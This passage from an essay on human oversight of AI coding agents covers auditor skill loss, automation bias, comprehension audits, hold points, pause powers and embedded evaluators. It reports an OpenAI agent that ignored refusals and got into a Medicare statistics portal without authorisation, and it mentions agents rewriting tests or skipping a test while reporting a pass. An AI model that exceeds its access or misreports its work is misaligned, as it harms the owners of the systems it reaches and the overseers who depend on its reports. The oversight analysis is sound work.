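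Watching is also difficult. Earlier studies had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, whoever has to check its decisions has "an impossible task" and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

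An auditor examines finished work and can spend a day on one trace, so the half-hour limit matters less to her than to someone watching a control panel. But the loss of knowledge matters just as much. A programmer who has spent ten years fixing appointment software knows that clock changes cause trouble and can use that knowledge in audits. Her successor, who has only ever approved agents' work, may never have seen a clock change cause a fault.

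Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. Recent experiments have tested part of her argument by measuring whether people learn less when AI does the work.

### Two experiments with programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

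The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper calls this a 17% difference, but it is closer to 15% of the total points. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

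The gap was largest on debugging questions, which matters for auditors because finding faults is much of their job. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24% and were also the slowest. Two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the people rather than the approach.

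Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Anthropic sells coding agents, so this result runs against its commercial interest.

In the second experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered twelve questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions.

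| Question about the student's own code | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Overall, agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. The gap was biggest in recognising snippets, which an auditor doesn't need to do. The groups were almost equal at predicting what a change will do, which is much closer to her job. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how the website behaves without learning its code.

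The students then had to add features to their own code with only the chatbot to help. There was no statistically significant difference between agent users' scores and the others'. In the researchers' statistical model, agent users' better starting code raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, but their poorer understanding of it lowered their scores by about 20, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

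When they had the agent, students with weak web-programming skills produced code as good as the stronger students' but understood it less well. An auditor therefore can't infer from a sound pull request that its author could explain it.

Reviewing the agent's changes may help a little. Seven students who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who at some point accepted changes by sending another prompt. The students who accepted changes by file also knew more about web programming to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

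AI assistance doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. The same paper cites trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

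Together, these studies are good evidence that people who hand over the work learn less about it, but they are weaker evidence about auditors. Each of the two programming experiments took place in a single session, so neither shows whether an expert loses skill over years of supervising. The participants were also making something, whereas an auditor examines what someone else has made.

### Automation bias

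Knowledge doesn't help an auditor who stops looking because the software reports that all is well. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes two kinds of error that people make when they rely on automated cues instead of seeking information themselves. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The clinic's auditor would make this error if she overlooked the shared-phone problem because the reviewing agent hadn't mentioned it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice. The auditor would make this error if she accepted the reviewing agent's report that no agent had opened patient records while the access log in front of her showed that one had.

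Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid responded far less often than those with only the instruments. An aid can therefore make people miss things they would have noticed without it.

Making an auditor accountable, for example by putting her name on a form, may achieve little if she doesn't feel responsible for the result. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the professional pilots they studied, it had no significant effect on performance. They found afterwards that pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, though those pilots may simply have been more careful people. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment as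 evidence that people check more when they feel accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise describes its results in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable.

The pilots also tended to remember expected signals that had never appeared. An auditor could make the same mistake when writing up her conclusion a week later, so she should record what she sees as she works.

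*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, considers the user, the technical design and the organisation as sources of automation bias. Training addresses only the user. If the clinic's software shows a large green tick before the auditor has opened the evidence, or if her manager allows ten minutes per release, more training may not help her much.

### What the role requires

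The table lists six competences, each with a task it serves and a practical way to test it at the clinic.

| Competence | What the auditor uses it for | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The domain | Noticing that working code does the wrong thing for patients | Show her the two-sentence request and ask which cases it leaves open |
| System structure | Working out what else a change could affect | Ask her to trace a patient's reply from the phone to the calendar |
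| Common agent failures | Looking where agents cut corners, such as in rewritten tests | Give her a trace in which the agent skipped a test and reported a pass |
| Weighing evidence | Choosing between records that disagree | Give her the agent's summary and a conflicting access log |
| Sampling | Stating what a clean sample supports | Ask what finding no faults in 299 changes shows |
| Judgement to refuse | Withholding approval when evidence is missing | Give her an incomplete file an hour before a planned release |

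Several people can share the first five. For example, a receptionist may know the domain better than any programmer, and a statistician can draw the sample. Whoever signs the conclusion needs the sixth, and enough of the others to know when to ask for help.

Existing assurance schemes mostly don't test what people understand. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, this certification shows that management processes exist but not that the staff understand their work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for an outside evaluator's independence and access, but it doesn't require access to the underlying code or to the people who built the system. The EU's AI Act comes closer. It requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to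 understand the systems' capabilities and limits, but it doesn't specify how well.

American regulators have given banks more developed guidance on the risks of the models they use. They expect banks to document their models, log important problems found in use and fix them. But when they revised the guidance in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope because the technology is new and changing quickly.

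The licensing of nuclear reactor operators and pilots is a better precedent because it examines the person, but those exams cover machines whose principles engineers understand well. A question about how a reactor behaves may stay valid for decades, while a list of common agent failures could be out of date after the next model release, so auditors of agents would need retesting more often. An employer can judge any AI audit credential by checking whether candidates had to find a fault in unfamiliar work or only describe what a standard requires.

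### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose comprehension audits for leading AI laboratories. Independent auditors would question the people who direct AI research and accept its results, and would pause a piece of work if nobody understood it well enough. No one has tried this yet.

The auditors need the technical knowledge of subject experts. They first choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changed the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of pull requests. The auditors choose some contributions for their importance or because they show signs of little review, and ideally choose others at random. They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.

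The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last ninety minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must disclose anything they learned after the work was finished, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

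Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, but good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results is enough. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands. No one person has to know everything, but for each important question at least one of the people responsible must have an adequate answer.

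The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing a less serious gap. After a failure, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the contributors fix the problem and the auditors confirm the fix. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold.

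Staff may be blamed for systems they couldn't realistically understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues respond that understanding is a collective duty and that a failure must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review. That helps, but a team whose failed audit delays a major launch may still face informal consequences.

In the proposed pilot, two external auditors would carry out 22 audits in about three months, using an estimated 1,000 hours of their own time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time. These figures exclude training the auditors and giving them access. Each audit would take about 45 auditor hours. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance would require 90 audits, or about 4,000 auditor hours at the same rate.

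The pilot would measure whether auditors agree with each other and whether the process fits the time allowed. It couldn't show whether the examination works, because staff might pass either because they understand their work or because the auditors ask poor questions. The pilot could test this by including people who had spent a day studying an AI summary of a contribution but had no part in making it, without telling the auditors which people these were. If the auditors passed them too, the examination would be measuring preparation.

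Shen and Tamkin's early trials support testing people under observation. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite strict warnings. A written test that auditors take at their desks could have the same problem.

### Does anyone have to understand the code?

Comprehension audits assume that somebody has to understand how the software works. The operator who ran a healthcare platform without software training would probably fail one. Some people at the laboratories expect to understand even less of how their own software works. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a future stage in which staff "steer by intent and monitor by exception" while hundreds or thousands of agents run.

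The best argument for requiring the auditor to understand the implementation is that she can ask for evidence only about dangers she can imagine. If she knows that the clinic's system finds appointments by phone number, she is likely to wonder what happens when two patients share one. An auditor who knows only the intended outcome might approve a hundred successful tests without thinking of that case. She could ask an AI to explain the code, but unless she can check the explanation, it is just another unverified claim. Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging also suggest that people who delegate coding become worse at finding faults in code.

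Those who think outcomes, evidence and permissions are enough can answer that reading code is slow, misses many faults, and takes time away from asking receptionists what they need, confirming that a backup restores or checking which records an agent could open. Balepur and colleagues' results give this view some support, since students who had understood less of their code predicted the effects of changes about as well as the others. And if agents produce more than anyone can read, requiring auditors to fully understand the implementation means either slowing the work down or having them claim an understanding they don't have.

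A sensible middle position is for the auditor to understand which data the system uses, how its parts depend on each other and where an agent could do damage. She would read the code only where a fault could cause serious harm. This is a judgement about how best to use her time, and no experiment has tested it yet.

A suitable experiment would give auditors copies of real projects containing planted faults, such as a wrong calculation, a missing safeguard, a misread request and an excessive permission. Researchers would randomly assign half of the auditors to spend twenty hours on the code and its structure, and the other half to spend twenty hours on outcomes, evidence and permissions. They would then compare how many serious faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and whether its auditors made the right decision about release. If one group found 50% of the faults and the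 other 35%, each group would need about 170 chances to find a fault for researchers to detect the difference reliably. If each auditor reviewed one project with ten faults, each group would need at least 17 auditors, and probably more, because one auditor's successes and failures aren't independent. Results for each type of fault would matter more than which group found more faults overall, since code readers may catch the wrong calculation while the others catch the misread request.

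### Keeping auditors in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. An auditor could similarly fix one fault a month without AI, or examine one change from its code and logs before opening the agent's summary. If she writes down her own conclusion first, she can compare it with the reviewing agent's and see what each missed. The trials of AI and learning suggest this kind of practice could help, because people kept more skill when they did the thinking and used AI for hints or explanations. But those trials don't show how much practice an experienced auditor needs to stay competent.

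Practice on familiar faults isn't enough either. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for working out what has gone wrong. A clinic could take an old incident that the auditor hasn't heard about, give her the records from before anyone discovered it, and see whether she finds it.

Seeded faults can test the auditor as well as the project's checks. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray. If a colleague plants 20 faults in an auditor's samples over a year and she finds 12, her estimated recognition rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better than assuming she recognises every fault, and she can use it to decide how many changes to examine.

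Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer, so they performed worse. An auditor who meets too many planted faults could likewise start redoing all the agents' work. The clinic can reduce this risk by planting only a few, telling the auditor in advance that some faults are planted, and revealing each one soon after she gives her verdict. The colleague should plant them only in copies of the code, so that a fault the auditor misses can't reach a patient.

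## When the check must come before the action, and who may stop the work

An auditor can recognise a fault as soon as she sees it and still be too late to prevent the harm. The amount of harm depends largely on the detection delay, the time between a faulty action and its discovery by someone able to respond.

### How much happens before anyone looks

Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each takes 60 actions an hour, such as editing a file or sending a message. Together they take 6,000 actions an hour. If an auditor examines the logs once a day, up to 144,000 actions may have taken effect since she last looked. If she examines them every hour, the maximum is 6,000. The audit takes time too, so if she needs two hours to reach a conclusion, the agents will have taken another 12,000 actions by then.

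Hourly audits are better only if they are as thorough as the daily ones. Suppose an agent keeps following a wrong rule, and each daily audit has a 10% chance of revealing it. The auditor will need ten audits on average. If *T* is the time between audits and *q* is the chance that one audit reveals the fault, the expected delay is

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

The half is there because the fault starts, on average, midway between two audits. For the daily audit, the expected delay is 9.5 days. If the auditor spreads the same reading over 24 hourly audits, each has only about a 0.44% chance of revealing the fault, and the expected delay is still about 9.5 days. To shorten the delay, a person or software has to examine more of the work. A single harmful action is harder to catch than a continuing fault, because the auditor may get only one chance to notice it.

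### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent read aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

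The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The table follows the timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled from them. Dates are in Australian time, so the access on 18 June appears as 19 June.

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June, around 4–5 am | |
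| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 am | 29 days |
| The agency's security staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | About 36 hours |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 days |

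OpenAI and Services Australia could both have responded, but neither noticed the access as it happened. OpenAI, which could restrict its agents, took nearly eight weeks to find out what one of them had done. It found the access by searching back through what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia, which could repair the portal, heard nothing for twelve weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the access.

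OpenAI said it spent the time between its discovery and its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking before raising an alarm is reasonable, but a short warning in August would have let Services Australia start its own checks a month earlier. OpenAI then sent the email to a public tip-off mailbox, which staff checked once a day.

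OpenAI has since shortened the delay. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which let it notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports at least four accesses to Australian government sites by September, including the one at Medicare.

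On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government has not yet said what the deadline for companies would be.

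A reporting deadline limits how long a company can stay silent once it knows, but it does not affect the first 54 days. A live alarm that sounds when an agent is already inside the portal can only limit the damage.

### Which actions can wait for an audit

A hold point is a stage that work cannot pass until an authorised person releases it. It is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. The harm it prevents is roughly

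*p* × *c* × *H*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the chance that the person catches the mistake, and *H* is the harm that would remain even if an audit found the mistake afterwards.

Suppose 1% of the clinic agent's texts are wrong, a person would catch half of the wrong ones, and each wrong text costs a patient £20 in wasted time. Checking one text prevents an expected 10p of harm (0.01 × 0.5 × £20). If the checker earns £30 an hour and takes two minutes, the check costs £1, so it isn't worthwhile. If the agent is about to send one text to all 8,000 patients, the harm from a wrong text (*H*) is £160,000, and the same £1 check prevents an expected £800 of harm.

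*H* depends mainly on whether the team can undo the action and how many people it reaches. The table shows a sensible default for each combination.

| | Reaches few people | Reaches many people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Audit afterwards: editing a private copy of the code | Staged release: a new version of the rescheduling feature |
| Hard to undo | Spending or access limit: texting one patient, ordering supplies | Hold point: texting every patient, deleting records, sending data outside the clinic |

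The auditor should ask for proof that an action is easy to undo. Deleting a record should count as reversible only if somebody has already restored one from the backup. The team must also be able to undo the action before it causes harm. It can reverse a code change in minutes, but it can't recall text messages the faulty code has already sent.

A limit on what agents can do between audits sets a known maximum on the loss. If the clinic's software lets agents send 20 texts an hour and somebody audits them daily, at most 480 wrong texts can go out between audits. The clinic can also choose the limit based on how many wrong texts it could tolerate. If it could tolerate 50, it can allow about two texts an hour with a daily audit, or 50 an hour with an hourly one. The limit has to apply to totals as well as single actions, because an agent that needs approval for purchases over £200 could make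 nine purchases of £190 without approval, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule.

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the clinic starts with 400 of its 8,000 patients. A fault that affects one patient in 100 has a 98% chance of affecting someone in the first group. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 33%. The clinic also has to hear about the fault, which won't happen if a receptionist corrects a wrong appointment without reporting it.

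No one would have set a hold point before the agent used the Medicare portal, because looking up public statistics is harmless and agents do it thousands of times. An access limit suits this case better. According to Information Age, the agent had failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body before it turned to the portal, and Albanese said the portal also put up blocks telling it "no". A rule that an agent must stop and ask when an outside system refuses it might have ended the run before any harm occurred. Because an agent that disregards one refusal may disregard another, software outside the agent would have to enforce that rule.

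### How many hold points a person can handle

An approver who has four hours a day for hold points and spends ten minutes on each can handle 24 a day, or one in every 6,000 actions the 100 agents take. If 1% of the agents' actions needed approval, there would be 1,440 requests a day, which would take 240 hours to review.

Approvers under that load tend to stop reading. The paid testers did too, refusing fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had seen. Each new hold point can therefore weaken the others. Suppose a project has 20 requests a day, two of them dangerous, and the approver catches half of the dangerous ones, or one a day. The team then adds 80 requests, one of them dangerous, and her catch rate falls to 20%. She now reviews five times as many requests but stops only 0.6 dangerous actions a day. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a team should first decide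 how much attention it has and then reserve it for the most harmful actions. Automated checks and limits have to cover the rest.

At a real hold point, work stays stopped if no one answers. If work instead goes ahead after an hour of silence, the approver only has a chance to veto it, which is level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

### Limits before the trade, surveillance afterwards

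Trading firms have dealt with this problem for longer. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Old code on that server kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks.

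The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the failures in a 2013 order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block trades. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within a second. Knight relied on staff to watch a display of trades already made. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

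Knight had broken an SEC rule adopted in 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to a market to have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these limits itself. Its surveillance staff must also receive a report of each trade immediately afterwards, because some misconduct, such as placing orders to mislead other traders, shows up only when staff look at several orders together, even though each one is within the limits.

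The auditor of an agent project can use the same division of labour, with software enforcing limits before an action and people looking for patterns afterwards. She can also check whether each written limit is connected to something that can block an action. The comparison is weaker for limits on content, because software can check an order's price and size in microseconds but has no comparable number to check for the harm in a text sent to the wrong patient.

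### What the auditor must have the power to do

Someone must be able to act on the audit's findings. An auditor needs five powers, and each can be formally granted but fail in practice.

The auditor must be able to see everything relevant to her conclusion, including refused tool calls, access settings and the messages in which people made decisions. If the team chooses which records she sees, she can report only on those records.

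She must be able to pause the agents. The pause should withdraw their access, because an instruction to stop works only if they obey it. At 6,000 actions an hour, a pause that takes five minutes to take effect allows 500 more actions. Sub-agents and scheduled jobs may also keep running after the main agent stops. The clinic should rehearse a pause and time it from the order to the last action. It also makes sense to let many people stop the work but only a few restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a late one.

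The auditor must be able to refuse a release, as the operator of the healthcare platform could. A manager may need the right to overrule her, but should have to do so in writing and under their own name, and shouldn't be the one whose deadline is at stake.

Ordering a rollback to the previous version requires more preparation. While Knight was losing money, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and the old code then started sending orders from those too. A team needs to have practised the rollback and to know what it will not restore, such as a database the new version has already changed.

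Finally, she must be able to report outside the team, for instance to the board, a customer or a regulator, without putting her job at risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn less if staff believe talking to them is dangerous.

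### Independence, and the outside evaluators

Few people at the clinic could audit the rescheduling feature without a conflict of interest. A late release counts against the product manager, and a programmer who wrote the agent's instructions would be judging their own work. A small clinic may not be able to avoid every conflict, but it can swap auditors with another clinic and state any remaining conflicts in the conclusion.

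AI companies are now testing a larger version of this arrangement. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring independent evaluators inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work there, and set the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

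| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

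Altman had promised "employee-like access", and Anthropic has come closer to providing it. At OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Some engagements are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment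 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

Access alone doesn't make evaluators independent. The companies choose their evaluators, and Reuters had reported earlier in October that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Goodfire will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is useful, but it resembles consulting more than auditing, and Goodfire would be badly placed to judge a training run it had helped fix.

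Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so neither fact rules out independence. But in the United States, listed companies must by law have an audit, a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor, and a regulator inspects the auditor's work. AI evaluators have none of these protections, and a company can decline to invite them back.

Redaction creates a harder problem, because the evidence that best supports a finding may also be a trade secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the heavy redactions in METR's November report make its findings harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. His reason may be sound, but a company would give the same reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing. A second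 evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, could see the unredacted evidence and state whether it supports the conclusion.

None of the reported terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or refuse a release. Evaluators have part of the first of the five powers and a restricted form of the last.

### Who answers for a failure

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The valve had stuck open, and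 much of the blame fell on the operators, who had taken the light to mean it was closed.

The clinic's product manager could end up in the same position. She approved the release with only the agent's summary to go by. If the wrong appointments move, the clinic can point to her approval, although nobody gave her the time or the records to check the work properly.

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people.

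But these duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and, for systems covered by product-safety law, 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They also cover only high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage of patients, so a feature for rescheduling appointments would probably fall outside them. Even for a triage system, Article 14 is about overseeing the finished system in use, so it doesn't require anyone to read the code an agent wrote.

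Professional rules fill part of the gap. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models. It recommends giving a model only the tools and permissions it needs, requiring a person to approve high-impact actions, and having the system that receives a request, rather than the model, decide whether to allow it. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, had strict rules on human responsibility long before coding agents existed. An authorised developer must sign each upload with a personal key, and a small team manually reviews packages that are new to the collection, mainly for licensing problems. The team can refuse a package and may take weeks to decide. This review is a hold point, but it covers only new packages, and a developer's signature on a later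 update doesn't show that they read it.

Another approach is to hold the company responsible instead of the person nearest the fault. After the Medicare incident, Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review recommended considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct, and companies that report incidents promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This puts the duty on the people who can pay for monitoring and access limits. The protection is important because a company that faces the same penalty whether or not it reports has a reason to stay quiet.

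### An approver without time or power

Many organisations will still meet their obligations by naming an approver on a form. The protection this adds depends on whether the approver examines the release, recognises the fault and can enforce a refusal. Suppose she has time to examine 10% of releases properly, she recognises half of the serious faults in those, and her manager accepts half of her refusals. She would then stop 2.5% of releases with serious faults (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5).

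Even that small gain can disappear if other people relax because she is there. Suppose the team's own checks used to stop half of all faulty releases. If the team becomes slightly less careful and stops only 45%, then 55% reach the approver and about 54% get past her to patients, compared with 50% before she had the job.

Naming her may still be worthwhile. It gives patients and investigators somebody to ask, and she may press for more time because her reputation is at risk. Managers may also hesitate to overrule a recorded refusal. But these benefits require her to have some influence already, and the study of airline pilots described earlier found no significant effect when researchers imposed accountability from outside.

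An auditor can check whether an approver has real power by asking how many minutes she has for each release, when she last refused one, and what happened next. A year without refusals may mean the work was good, so the clinic could also send her a copy of a release with a planted fault and see whether she stops it. If the clinic can't give her enough time or let her refusals stand, it should record the work as released without human review and rely on limits and staged releases, which would at least protect some patients.
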